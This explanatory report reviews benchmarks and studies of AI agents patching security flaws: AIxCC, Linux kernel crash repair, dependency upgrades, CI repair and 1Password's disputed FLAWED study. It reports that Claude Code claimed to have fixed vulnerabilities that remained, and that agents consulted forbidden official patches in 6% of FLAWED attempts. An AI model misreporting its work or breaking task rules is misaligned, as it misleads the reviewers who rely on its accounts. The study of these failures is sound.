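The largest project, Wireshark, had 4.9 million lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. The next largest were the encryption library OpenSSL (909,000 lines), which had no planted flaw, and systemd (740,000), which manages services on most Linux computers. The median project had about 120,000 lines. DARPA says the systems analyzed 54 million lines, but the 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list add up to less than 10 million. DARPA apparently counted a project again for each task that used it, and Wireshark was used in seven.

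Wireshark contained 12 of the 63 planted flaws, more than any other project. The organizers meant most of these to test patching, so they made them easy to find. But the project's size caused problems before patching began. Wireshark came with 47 programs for testing different parts of its code, and the compiled versions took up about 1 terabyte of disk space. Two leading systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, stopped scoring around the time they received this task or soon after. Zhang and colleagues think full disks are the most likely cause, though the logs are too incomplete to be sure.

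Slow builds also prevented a repair. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw because it had dozens of tasks to handle at once. For one Wireshark flaw, building the program took most of that time, and Atlantis produced no working patch. One of its patching agents fixed the same flaw when Zhang and colleagues ran it separately.

These failures could also occur in large production systems, which often have slow, heavy builds too. They also make the contest a poor measure of the models' ability to repair code. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

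### Reviewing the patches by hand

To measure repair separately, Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 planted flaws to two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, under laboratory conditions. MultiRetrieval is a simple agent from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. Each agent received the PoC, the sanitizer report and the crash stack, and had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that built, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests.

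| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws correctly fixed | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 (84%) | 33 (52%) | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 (90%) | 31 (49%) | 45.6% |

Weak grading (S − B in the earlier equation) accounts for 32 points with Claude Code and 41 with MultiRetrieval, compared with a gap of 38 points on PatchBench. Because the AIxCC flaws were new, memorized fixes can't explain these results. This strengthens the case that weak grading alone can greatly inflate a score.

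Zhang and colleagues also report that 16% to 21% of patches from Atlantis and Buttercup, two of the more accurate finalists, were semantically incorrect. That range isn't directly comparable because it is the share of the teams' counted submissions that the contest rejected, and under DARPA's rules a patch could also count as inaccurate if it didn't build or didn't stop another team's PoC. Both systems had also filtered their patches before submitting them.

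Some of the wrong patches show that a repair can depend on a project's own conventions. Mongoose, a small web server, keeps a combined copy of its source code in one file, but the sanitizer report named only the separate files. The agents patched those and missed the combined copy. In Wireshark, the agents confused the length stated in a network packet with the length the program has verified. An attacker can set the stated length to anything, so a safety check that relies on it can be bypassed.

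Other patches removed the flaw but changed the program's behavior. Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, had a planted flaw that let an archive write files outside the target folder. One patch checked where each symbolic link (a file that points to another file) led, but also rewrote relative links as absolute ones. Those links would break if a user moved the unpacked folder. The functional tests did not detect the change.

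Running Claude Code on all 63 flaws cost about $120 in model fees, and reviewing its patches took one person a week. A company that wants semantically correct patches may therefore spend far more on reviewing them than on generating them.

### The 2026 rerun

Team Atlanta repeated the experiment with ten combinations of agents and models, all current in February 2026. The flaws, the automatic checks and the information given to the agents stayed the same. Reviewers from the same group again judged every patch that passed the checks.

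| Agent | Flaws correctly fixed | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 33 (52%) | about 62% |
| Weakest 2026 combination | about 36 (57%) | about 60% |
| Best 2026 combinations | about 45 (71%) | about 80% |

The agent software changed along with the models, so the gain of about 12 flaws is not due to better models alone. The comparison may also understate the progress, because the 2025 agent got credit for a flaw if any of its three runs fixed it, while each 2026 combination had only one run, with up to three attempts. With only one run each, differences of a few flaws between the 2026 combinations could be due to chance.

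About a fifth of the passing patches from the best combinations were still wrong. Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches for 34 different flaws. Of these, 55 changed or broke normal behavior, 38 treated the symptom instead of the root cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak or incomplete. In four cases the reviewers could not agree whether a patch was wrong.

Choosing among several patches helped somewhat. Team Atlanta showed GPT-5.3 Codex the passing patches from different agents, without saying which were correct, and asked it to pick one. This did at least as well overall as the best single agent in the group, and three agents were usually enough. The method requires no reference patch, so a company could use it on a new flaw.

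Newer models have replaced all five that Team Atlanta tested, so current agents may well fix more than 45. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) also uses flaws from the competition, but only those from the Java delta scans, so its results don't extend this comparison.

Later reruns will also have a contamination problem. By October 2025 a public website gave partial details of the planted flaws, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now offers the competition tasks to anyone. Once tasks are public, someone has to plant new flaws to keep the benchmark free of known answers.

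### Are planted flaws easier to fix?

The projects in AIxCC are real, but a flaw that someone adds in a few weeks may be less entangled with the rest of the code than one that has been there for years. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, offers some evidence. Three of the flaws planted in curl were crude null-pointer errors (uses of an empty memory address) in handlers for made-up network protocols. Two more were in a new header parser and a new login method. He describes the flaws as straightforward and not deeply layered, though he did not look closely at the other projects.

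A flaw in an invented feature is probably easier to fix safely, because no users or other code rely on that feature. An agent could delete the whole feature. Zhang and colleagues list three planted flaws, including one in curl, that were backdoors marked with the word "flag" and only needed deleting.

Some flaws that were simple to fix were hard to find. Two null-pointer errors in curl could be triggered only by an input that passed through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and none of the finalists triggered them. The official results therefore combine the difficulty of finding flaws with the difficulty of fixing them, so a low overall success rate does not mean that the repairs were hard.

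Some planted flaws required more than a local change. In the image library libavif and in systemd, the root cause was far from the crash, and agents often patched the wrong place. PatchBench includes only flaws of this kind, and the best of the three AIxCC finalists tested on it solved 48.4%.

In the final, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only 61% of the real ones in the official count and 48% in the later count. Real flaws earned points too, so the teams had reason to fix them. The lower rates fit the idea that real flaws are harder to repair, but the two groups also contained different kinds of errors. Many of the real Java flaws made a program run out of memory or overflow its call stack. Zhang and colleagues found that patching systems struggled when a failure left few clues to its location, including with planted flaws such as infinite loops. With so few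 real flaws, the difference could have several causes.

### Test programs already in place

Every scored project came with standard build tools and at least one fuzz target, a small program that feeds test inputs into part of the code. Under DARPA's rules, a flaw counted only if an input to one of these targets could make the program crash. The Java targets could also detect some attacks that don't corrupt memory, such as making the program run an attacker's commands. AIxCC therefore covers more kinds of flaws than PatchBench, though a missing permission check would usually go undetected.

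Many internal products have no fuzz targets, and their builds may depend on private tools. Preparing each project for the 2024 semifinal took significant engineering work, so for the final the organizers switched to projects that worked with OSS-Fuzz. They also included five unscored tasks without fuzz targets. AIxCC therefore provides no success rate for code that hasn't been prepared in this way.

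## Dependencies: kernel crashes, library upgrades and build failures

The AIxCC projects came with builds and test programs that already worked. In a production system, a patch can look right in the file it changes and still fail because of other modules, the build, an outside library or an older release. Researchers have studied these dependencies in separate benchmarks on Linux kernel crashes, library upgrades and failed builds. In the library and build benchmarks, success rates fall when a fix must work with code or settings elsewhere. The kernel benchmarks mainly show how hard it is to judge a patch in a very large program.

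### Four kinds of dependency

Each kind can defeat a patch that looks reasonable on its own:

- Modules of one program call each other and share data. Suppose a patch makes a function return early when its input looks wrong. If the function had locked some shared data and now skips the unlocking step, other modules wait forever.
- The build and its configuration determine which code goes into the program and which tools compile it. A patch can compile on the agent's machine and fail in a customer's edition that uses an older compiler.
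- Outside libraries have version constraints. A project may be unable to install the fixed version of one library because another library requires the old one.
- Older releases and users depend on the code after it ships. A patch to the newest version doesn't protect customers on an older one, and it can break programs that rely on the old behavior.

### An invented upgrade

A hypothetical payroll application reads uploaded spreadsheets with a library called SheetReader, version 1.4, and prints payslips with another called PagePrinter, which itself uses SheetReader. A flaw in SheetReader lets a malicious spreadsheet read private files, and only version 2.0 fixes it. But the installed version of PagePrinter accepts only SheetReader 1.x. SheetReader 2.0 also returns amounts in dollars instead of cents, but the application still divides every amount by 100 before printing it.

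| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Require SheetReader 2.0 | The package manager refuses, because PagePrinter needs 1.x |
| Force the installation of 2.0 | PagePrinter calls a function that 2.0 removed, and printing crashes |
| Move to 1.9, the newest 1.x version | Everything installs and the tests pass, but the flaw remains |
| Upgrade both libraries | The flaw is gone, but every amount is 100 times too small |
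| Upgrade both and remove the division | The flaw is gone and the amounts are right |

The original exploit fails against all three patches that install version 2.0, so a PoC check would accept two bad patches along with the good one. The project's tests would catch the crash in printing, but they would catch the wrong amounts only if one of them compared a payslip with the expected figures.

The company may also support last year's release, which runs on a version of Python too old for SheetReader 2.0. Its engineers would then have to write their own fix for SheetReader 1.4.

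### Crashes in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one of the few public codebases comparable in size to a large industrial system. It has more than 20 million lines of code in about 50,000 files, and much of that code runs at the same time. Each subsystem, such as networking or file storage, has its own maintainers and coding conventions.

In *KGym*, Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 279 kernel crashes that Google's fuzzer Syzkaller had found and developers had fixed. They gave each model the crash report and some source files, and counted a patch as successful if the PoC then ran for ten minutes without a crash. The best model stopped 2 of the 279 crashes (0.72%), or 15 (5.38%) when the researchers gave it the files that needed changing. Few of the official fixes were large (178 changed a single function, and only 44 changed more than one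 file), so the models of the time evidently had trouble even with small kernel repairs.

Success rates rose quickly once agents could search the code and test their patches. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, Live-kBench, from 534 crashes reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, stopped 74.2% of them. The bugs differ from those used in 2024, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but bug selection is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Agents using the newer models released since then may well score higher.

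However, only 19.9% of Opus 4.5's patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix. Another language model judged the match, accepting only patches with the same structure and logic as the fix, apart from details such as variable names. It agreed with people on 71 of the 79 patches that they had also compared. Matching is too strict a standard and the PoC check is too lenient, so Huang and colleagues place the true share of valid patches between the two figures, which are 54 percentage points apart.

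Narrowing the range is difficult because the kernel has no comprehensive test suite. *From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a survey of research on kernel bugs, points out that a wrong patch can freeze the system or silently corrupt data without failing any test. The developers' fix is also a demanding standard for a first attempt. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) describes how kernel developers email a patch to a public list, receive comments and post revised versions until a maintainer accepts one. Huang and colleagues compare the agent's patch with the accepted version.

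The PoC check can also reject a good patch. Gemini 3 Pro failed to stop 52 of the crashes in any of ten attempts. In some of these cases, its patch fixed the original bug, but the same input then reached an older bug elsewhere in the kernel and caused another crash.

### Build time and knowing the file

Testing a kernel patch takes a lot of computing. For *kAgent* (2025), which introduced a repair agent also known as CrashFixer, researchers used two clusters of 37 machines with 88 virtual processors each. Their system had run more than 500,000 kernel building and patching experiments.

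Live-kBench gives agents a command that sends a patch to such a cluster, which compiles the kernel and runs the PoC five times. Testing a patch that compiles takes about 20 minutes, even though the system stores partly compiled kernels in advance. With Gemini 3 Pro, an average attempt included fewer than two tests, which took 33 minutes in total, while the model's own work took about 5. Each test cost only about $0.28, so the main drawback of testing was how long it took.

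Huang and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback, and of also telling the agent which files the developers had changed. The figures are averages over three runs with Gemini 3 Pro and no spending limit.

| Help given to the agent | Stopped the crash | Matched the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| No kernel tests | 58.1% | 15.0% |
| Kernel tests | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| Kernel tests and the files to change | 69.4% | 17.2% |

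Kernel tests helped the agent stop more crashes but hardly changed how often its patches matched the official fix. Seeing the PoC had a similar effect on results for the Go bugs in the Northwestern study. The tests may also have led to more correct patches that differ in design from the official fix, which the match rate doesn't count.

Naming the files lowered the crash score by 5.7 points and raised the match rate by 1.9 points. One likely reason is that the agent suppressed the crash in some other file less often. The gain in matches is small enough to be chance. Naming the files mattered much less than in 2024, when it raised the number of crashes stopped from 2 to 15. Current agents can often find the right file themselves, so most of the remaining difficulty is probably in understanding what the code there should do.

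The 20-minute tests did not keep the crash score low either, which suggests that slow builds, at least those of this length, are a smaller obstacle when the harness allows enough time.

Live-kBench also compares older and newer bugs, which Lee and colleagues had tried with only 30 flaws. Over ten runs, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 77.8% of crashes fixed before its training data ended and 72.9% of those fixed later. It matched the official fix in 16.7% of attempts on the older bugs and 13.6% on the newer ones. Huang and colleagues describe the advantage on older bugs as up to 25%, which is a relative figure. The gap in matches was about 3 percentage points on an average attempt and 7 when they counted the best of ten attempts.

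The older and newer bugs had fixes of similar size and came mostly from the same subsystems, so contamination is a plausible cause of the gaps. With 218 older and 316 newer bugs, chance could also explain gaps this small. The result suggests that the effect of contamination, B − U in the earlier equation, is only a few points for these bugs.

The benchmark contains only crashes that a fuzzer found, whereas *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) includes the "Copy Fail" kernel flaw.

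### When a library upgrade breaks the program

A library upgrade can stop a program from building. *BUMP* (2024) collected 571 such upgrades from 153 Java projects, and *Byam* (2025) used them to test whether language models could repair the compilation failures. The model o3-mini removed 78% of the individual errors but fully repaired only 27% of the builds. A single remaining error can stop a program from compiling, so a model can fix most errors and still leave most builds broken.

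Agents do better, but an upgrade can also change behavior without causing a compilation error. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built DepBench from 203 upgrades in five programming ecosystems. In each case a bot had proposed the new version and a person had to change the source code to make it work. The researchers checked four versions of each project:

- The original project passes its tests.
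- With the upgrade and the new tests, but without the developers' code changes, it fails.
- With the upgrade, the new tests and the code changes, it passes.
- With the new tests and the code changes, but without the upgrade, it fails.

Together, these checks show that the task requires both the upgrade and the code changes. The agents never saw the new tests. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, did best, completing 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). The same model completed only 70 in Claude Code. All ten combinations of model and harness failed on the same 65 tasks.

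The most common failure, found in 36.5% of the failed runs, was an incomplete change, in which the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In 31.5%, the program ran but produced the wrong result. Some runs had both problems. Two AI models assigned these labels and agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the test may be at fault. A Go library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed its identifiers from int to int64, an integer type that always occupies 64 bits. Two agents adopted the new type where the program calls the library, but a helper function still converted the identifiers back to int. Both patches failed the hidden test, which required int64 there too, although the library's upgrade guide allows converting back to int. Like some of PatchEval's original tests, this one may have required the developers'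 particular solution.

Another case involves a real change in behavior. In the database ArcadeDB, a new version of a query library raises an error, which the old version did not, when a program adds one to the largest value of a certain numeric type. The program still compiles without code changes, so an agent has to learn about the difference from the library's documentation or a test.

### Removing the vulnerability as well

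DepBench doesn't check for vulnerabilities. An agent could leave a vulnerable library in place and still have a working program, as with SheetReader 1.9 in the invented example. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether the vulnerability is gone and whether the program still works, using 307 upgrades in 43 open-source projects. Most of its authors work for Snyk, which sells a vulnerability scanner and a repair agent called Evo. In Snyk's customer data, 94% of the vulnerabilities found in libraries have a known fixed version, but customers have resolved only about 10%.

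To pass, the project must install its libraries, build, and pass every test it passed before, and a new scan must no longer find the targeted vulnerabilities. The researchers compared three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a script that only installs the version Snyk recommends. They report results separately for major upgrades, which change the first part of the version number and may deliberately break programs that use the library.

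| System | Project still works | Passed everything | Smaller upgrades (189) | Major upgrades (118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 64.2% | 46.9% | about 60% | 25% |
| Claude Code without the scan | 93.8% | 59.6% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Code with the scan | 92.8% | 77.5% | 88% | 61% |
| Snyk's Evo | 92.8% | 90.2% | 96% | 81% |

The three agents kept the project working about equally often but differed in how often they removed the vulnerability. Claude Code frequently chose a safer-looking upgrade that left at least some of the flaws in place. Without the scan, it failed 124 tasks, and in 70 of them it reported fixing vulnerabilities that were still there. A company that checked patches only with its own build and tests would have accepted many of them.

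There is reason for some caution about Evo's lead, because Snyk's scanner set the tasks and graded the results. Claude Code had no access to Snyk's data in one of its two setups, so it may have chosen versions with no known vulnerabilities in other databases. Evo's upgrades also introduced new known vulnerabilities in 62 attempts, compared with 30 and 33 for the two Claude Code setups, and the score does not reflect this. Of the 307 upgrades, 91 are in projects with at most four passing tests, and so few tests would miss many changes in behavior.

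The projects are also easier to work with than many industrial systems. Of 767 candidates, only 99 installed without private sources, built, ran their tests reliably and had a vulnerability. Pasiunaite and colleagues left out some very large projects, such as Apache Kafka, because these projects took too much time or memory.

*1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production* gives a more alarming figure, but it is a secondhand account of SCA RemBench, a benchmark of three coding tools on 25 repositories, and no original publication seems to be available. The "one in five" appears to restate an average score of about 82 out of 100 for compatibility, correctness and precision, which is not a count of broken patches.

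### Repairing failed builds

Many companies build and test every code change automatically, a practice called continuous integration (CI). A CI run can fail because of the code, but also because of a missing package, a wrong setting or a change in the machine that runs it. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) contains 567 CI failures from 103 Python projects. These are ordinary build failures rather than security flaws, but a security patch also has to pass CI.

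The models received the logs of the failed run and wrote one patch, and the researchers then reran the checks on GitHub. The best model, GPT-5-mini, repaired 18.9% of the failures. Its results varied greatly with the cause:

| Type of failure | Cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Code formatting | 121 | 35.5% |
| Code style and quality rules | 208 | 17.8% |
| Failed tests | 115 | 13.0% |
| Conflicting or missing libraries | 148 | 6.8% |
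| Machine or system environment | 32 | 3.1% |
| Project configuration | 34 | 2.9% |
| Package installation | 48 | 0% |

Each of the four models repaired fewer than 10% of the cases in each of the last four categories. A formatting error message usually gives the file and line, and the repair system could often fix the error by running the project's formatting tool. A library conflict is harder to fix because the message may list two incompatible requirements without showing which one to change.

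Finding the right file was not enough to repair a failure. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder each ranked a relevant file first in 42.5% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini repaired only half as many failures as DeepSeek-Coder.

The table probably exaggerates how much harder dependency problems are. One failed run can have several causes, and a repair counts only if it resolves all of them. If library conflicts often occur with other failures, that also lowers the repair rate for those conflicts. The models were also small or fairly old, and they couldn't rerun the build and try again, as current agents can. On the other hand, Muna and colleagues excluded builds that needed private machines or passwords, which are common inside companies.

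VulnBump shows that stronger agents still make mistakes of this kind. In 23 of Claude Code's failures, the fixed version of the library required a newer Python than the project used. The agent recorded that version only for newer Pythons, so the project kept the vulnerable one.

### Fixes missing from supported releases

A correct patch protects users only once it reaches the version they run. Open-source projects usually develop new code on a main branch and keep separate branches for older releases. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) explains that developers add security patches to each of these branches because many users don't run the latest version. A backport gap occurs when a fix exists on the main branch but not in a release the project still supports.

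Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes such gaps in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, an interview by Bressers (2026). He says that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the recorded change often named the security advisory. They then forgot to copy the fix to the release, or their automation for doing so failed. Small teams are especially likely to neglect this work. Attackers can use the public fix to work out how to attack the release.

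Nisimi estimates that his scans have found thousands of gaps, but he doesn't say in the interview how many he confirmed as exploitable.

Copying a fix is simple only while the branches remain similar. In the kernel benchmark that Mathai and colleagues built, thousands of changes could separate the version in which the fuzzer found a bug from the version that developers fixed, and the two could need very different repairs. The researchers therefore tested models on the version just before the official fix. This made the comparison fairer but left backporting out of the task, as most repair benchmarks do.

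Problems can also first appear after release. Luo and colleagues mention that in September 2026 Spotify reported an automated library upgrade that passed the company's existing safety checks but failed after deployment.

### Isolating the effect of dependencies

None of these studies varies the dependencies while keeping both the model and the type of flaw the same. VulnBump comes closest, since all three agents used the same model and did worse on major upgrades. But the major upgrades involved different libraries, flaws and projects from the smaller ones, and any of these could have contributed to the lower scores. The categories in CI-Repair-Bench differ in the same way. In the kernel experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the bugs and the model fixed, but they changed only what the agent knew, not the code's dependencies.

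Researchers could run a controlled experiment with existing tools by taking one vulnerable library and one application and preparing three fixed versions of the library. The first would only fix the flaw, the second would also change a function that the application calls, and the third would add a conflict with another library. The same agent would attempt all three upgrades many times, with the same exploit and tests of the application's behavior. Repeating this with other libraries and kinds of flaw would show how much of the difference in tasks, U − P in the earlier equation, comes from dependencies.

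## The 1Password study: six complex vulnerabilities, and its critics

Most fixes in the benchmarks above are short. In PatchEval, for example, 202 of the 230 reference fixes change a single file. Mierczuk and colleagues studied six harder cases, newly disclosed flaws whose official fixes span several files, functions or code paths. In their study, FLAWED ("fix-like artifacts with embedded defects"), two leading models made 6,480 attempts, and only 26.0% of the patches that counted were clean fixes. The three researchers worked at Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of 1Password, which sells a password manager and other security products. The study came out in August 2026, and many news reports omitted that it covered only complex flaws. Other security researchers then criticized its prompts, grading and wording, and 1Password issued a revised version in October.

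### Six flaws from the spring of 2026

The team started work on May 20 and chose flaws disclosed between March 26 and May 12, so the models were unlikely to have trained on the fixes. Explaining the choice in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), co-author Keith Hoodlet said that research on AI patching often uses flaws that are 6 to 18 months old. The team also wanted severe flaws, because a company in a hurry to fix one might turn to a language model. The six average 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

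| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, if the user takes some action | 8.3 | May 12 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code remotely without logging in | 9.8 | May 12 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Turn an ordinary local account into a more powerful one | 7.8 | April 29 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads | 10.0 | April 23 |
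| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code remotely after logging in | 8.8 | April 7 |
| Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications | Run code remotely without logging in | 9.8 | March 26 |

Chrome and the Linux kernel are among the largest open-source programs, so the study is one of the few to test repair on industrial-size code.

### The attempts and the graders

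GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. For each flaw, the team wrote nine prompts that imitated different developers and varied in how complete and correct their information was. Each prompt ran in three modes. The agent either wrote one patch and stopped, revised its patch with feedback from a validator, or explored freely. Every combination ran 20 times:

**3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts × 6 flaws × 2 models = 6,480 attempts**

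An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). At those rates, all the attempts together cost about $16,000, not including the work of confirming that a patch is complete.

The agents were not allowed to consult the official fixes, but some did so anyway. An automated check of each attempt's log flagged 400 attempts (6%) in which the agent had looked for the official patch. The team excluded these, which left 6,080 patches. This kind of check can miss cases that blocking network access would have prevented.

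Language models also graded the patches, using the official fix as the reference. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The team averaged the two grades because the models differed in how they judged their own work, and people looked at cases where the two models disagreed.

### Outcomes

In this study, a clean fix closes every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. Such a fix is close to a semantically correct patch.

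| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Clean fix | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most patches in the last row failed to remove the original flaw. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (山下, 2026), the Japanese news site ITmedia's summary of the revised paper, reports that 51.5% of all patches left the flaw in place and 4.5% added a new one, so about 2% did both. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a success rate of 47%. That figure probably combines the first two rows, which add up to 46.1%, and so includes patches that changed the program's behavior.

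Some of the behavior changes were subtle. Some patches altered how the program interpreted expressions, or rejected valid input along with malicious input. Others replaced an allowlist, which permits only listed items, with a denylist, which lets through anything its author forgot to block.

1Password says that clean-fix rates "varied considerably" across the six flaws. Each flaw had the same number of attempts, so the 26.0% is roughly an average of six rates. Models could reach that average by fixing every flaw about a quarter of the time, or by fixing three of them half the time and the other three almost never. In the first case, a company could generate several patches for a new flaw and expect one to be clean. In the second, extra attempts would rarely help with half of the flaws. Thousands of attempts make each of the six rates fairly precise, but they cover only six flaws.

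### Spring AI and the unsafe evaluator

1Password judged more than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw to be fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place.

The clearest example is Spring AI. The vulnerable code put a user's input into an expression and passed it to an evaluator, which interprets text as a small program and could run almost anything. In a simplified version, an application looks for documents with the expression `country == 'France'`, where France is what the user typed. If a user instead types a quotation mark followed by a command, the mark ends the country's name early and the evaluator runs the rest as code.

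Both models often escaped selected characters, marking them so that the evaluator reads them as ordinary text. In the simplified version, an escaped quotation mark no longer ends the name, so the attack fails. But the evaluator can still run commands, so an attacker only needs to find a character the patch missed or another place where input reaches the evaluator. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run such commands, so what the user types matters much less.

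1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page lists the share of robust fixes as 17%, roughly the 26.0% minus the fragile patches. Excluding fragile patches is a stricter standard than most benchmarks apply. PatchBench, for example, fails a narrow guard only if another input gets past it or the program's behavior changes, while 1Password's reviewers could call a patch fragile without an input that defeats it.

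### Correct and incorrect guidance

The agents' success depended on what people told them in the prompt. When the prompt gave only correct, carefully checked guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when it included incorrect information about the cause or the direction of the fix. The overall rate of 26.0% combines these conditions.

According to 山下, the rate of clean fixes in the revised paper fell from 24.7% when the prompt included no suggested fix to 7.4% when it included a plausible but wrong one. In some runs, the agent followed the wrong suggestion even after using its tools to find evidence against it.

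If these groups are otherwise comparable, correct guidance raised the rate by about 6 points over no suggested fix, while a wrong suggestion lowered it by 17. The harm from wrong suggestions matters to companies because the first report of a vulnerability often misidentifies the cause. The small benefit of correct guidance also suggests that finding the cause was only part of the difficulty. In the kernel experiment by Huang and colleagues, naming the files to change had a similarly small effect on how often patches matched the official fix.

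### Objections to the prompts and settings

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reviewed the published patches in September and concluded that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Wheeler summarizes its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran only at default reasoning settings.

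The objection to wrong-fix prompts is fair for the headline rate, because an average that includes deliberately misleading prompts depends on an arbitrary choice of mix. But excluding those prompts raises the rate only to 31%, so they explain little of the low result.

The ban on testing may matter more. Being unable to run its patch puts an agent at a disadvantage, and few real users would impose that restriction. The 31% probably still includes attempts made under it. But it's unclear how much testing would have helped. In the kernel experiment, tests helped Gemini 3 Pro stop many more crashes but hardly changed how often its patches matched the developers' fix.

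Low reasoning effort is a weaker explanation, at least for Opus 4.8, which ran at its default of high effort in the study, while GPT-5.5 ran at its default of medium. On PatchBench, where every model ran at medium effort, Opus 4.8 used the same Claude Code agent and correctly fixed 56.8% of the flaws. The large difference between the two studies must have come mainly from the flaws, the prompts or the grading, but the published results don't separate their effects.

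Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, after excluding attempts that seemed to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits itself calls this figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The count covers only about half as many patches as 1Password graded.

The two results therefore conflict much less than the dispute suggests. In the earlier equation, 86% is a PoC pass rate, S, and 26.0% is an estimate of B, the share of semantically correct patches. The 60-point gap between them is larger than the 38-point gap on PatchBench. It is at most a rough measure of weak grading, because the two figures cover different sets of patches and the lower one depends on the model graders. Still, by Trail of Bits' own count, an exploit check alone would have accepted most of these patches.

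Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a program, run with OpenAI, in which Trail of Bits engineers fix open-source software. The 1Password paper presents two patches from that program as a case study in the limits of AI patching. 1Password displays the study's findings on its website next to advertisements for its own products.

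### Errors in the grading

The most serious criticism concerns the automated grading. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer on flyingpenguin, collects several problems that Mierczuk and colleagues had reported later in their paper. The automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders were models, like the patch writers, so they could miss mistakes that both tend to make.

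The reference for Copy Fail was also wrong. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a count that is wrong by one, which they corrected in the next change. The graders received the first fix without the correction, so a patch with the same error looked right to them. The researchers later compared the rewritten functions with the corrected version:

| Model | Copy Fail patches compared | Contained the error | Noticed by the grader |
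|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 400 | 129 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 383 | 119 | 10 |

The graders missed 224 of the 248 faulty patches. If all 224 counted as adding a new flaw, the share of patches that did so would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had called all 224 clean, the true rate of clean fixes would be about 22% instead of 26%.

In Chrome, the flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved the error into a callback, a function that runs later. The graders accepted many of these as clean fixes.

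flyingpenguin calls the report false, but both of these errors made the models look better than they were. Correcting them would lower the 26.0%. Other errors may have worked in the opposite direction, since the graders disagreed with people on about a third of the patches and the two known problems concern only two of the six flaws. Many disagreements could also have been about whether a behavior change was serious, which would affect the split between 26.0% and 20.1% but not the 53.9%.

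The effect of wrong guidance is harder to dismiss. flyingpenguin quotes fix rates from the August paper of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance, and accepts that a difference this large would remain despite unreliable grading. The 65.0% is far above the 31% in 1Password's current account. The two sources may group the prompts differently, or the 65.0% may include fixes that changed behavior. The comparison holds if the graders erred about equally often with both kinds of prompt, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

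### No human baseline

Mierczuk and colleagues did not measure how often human developers write a clean fix for flaws like these on the first attempt. flyingpenguin objects that this leaves nothing to compare the 26.0% with, and mentions two faulty human fixes in the paper. One was the kernel's first fix for Copy Fail. The other, for the web server freenginx, let a client crash the program. flyingpenguin describes this as a human success rate of zero out of two.

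Two known failures are too few to establish a failure rate, and the study used the maintainers' fixes for the other flaws as its standard of correctness. The objection is still a good one, because 26% from a model that costs under $3 per attempt would look quite different if skilled developers got half of such fixes wrong at first than if they nearly always succeeded. The missing baseline limits what the study can show about replacing people, but it matters less to whether a company can trust an agent's patch without review.

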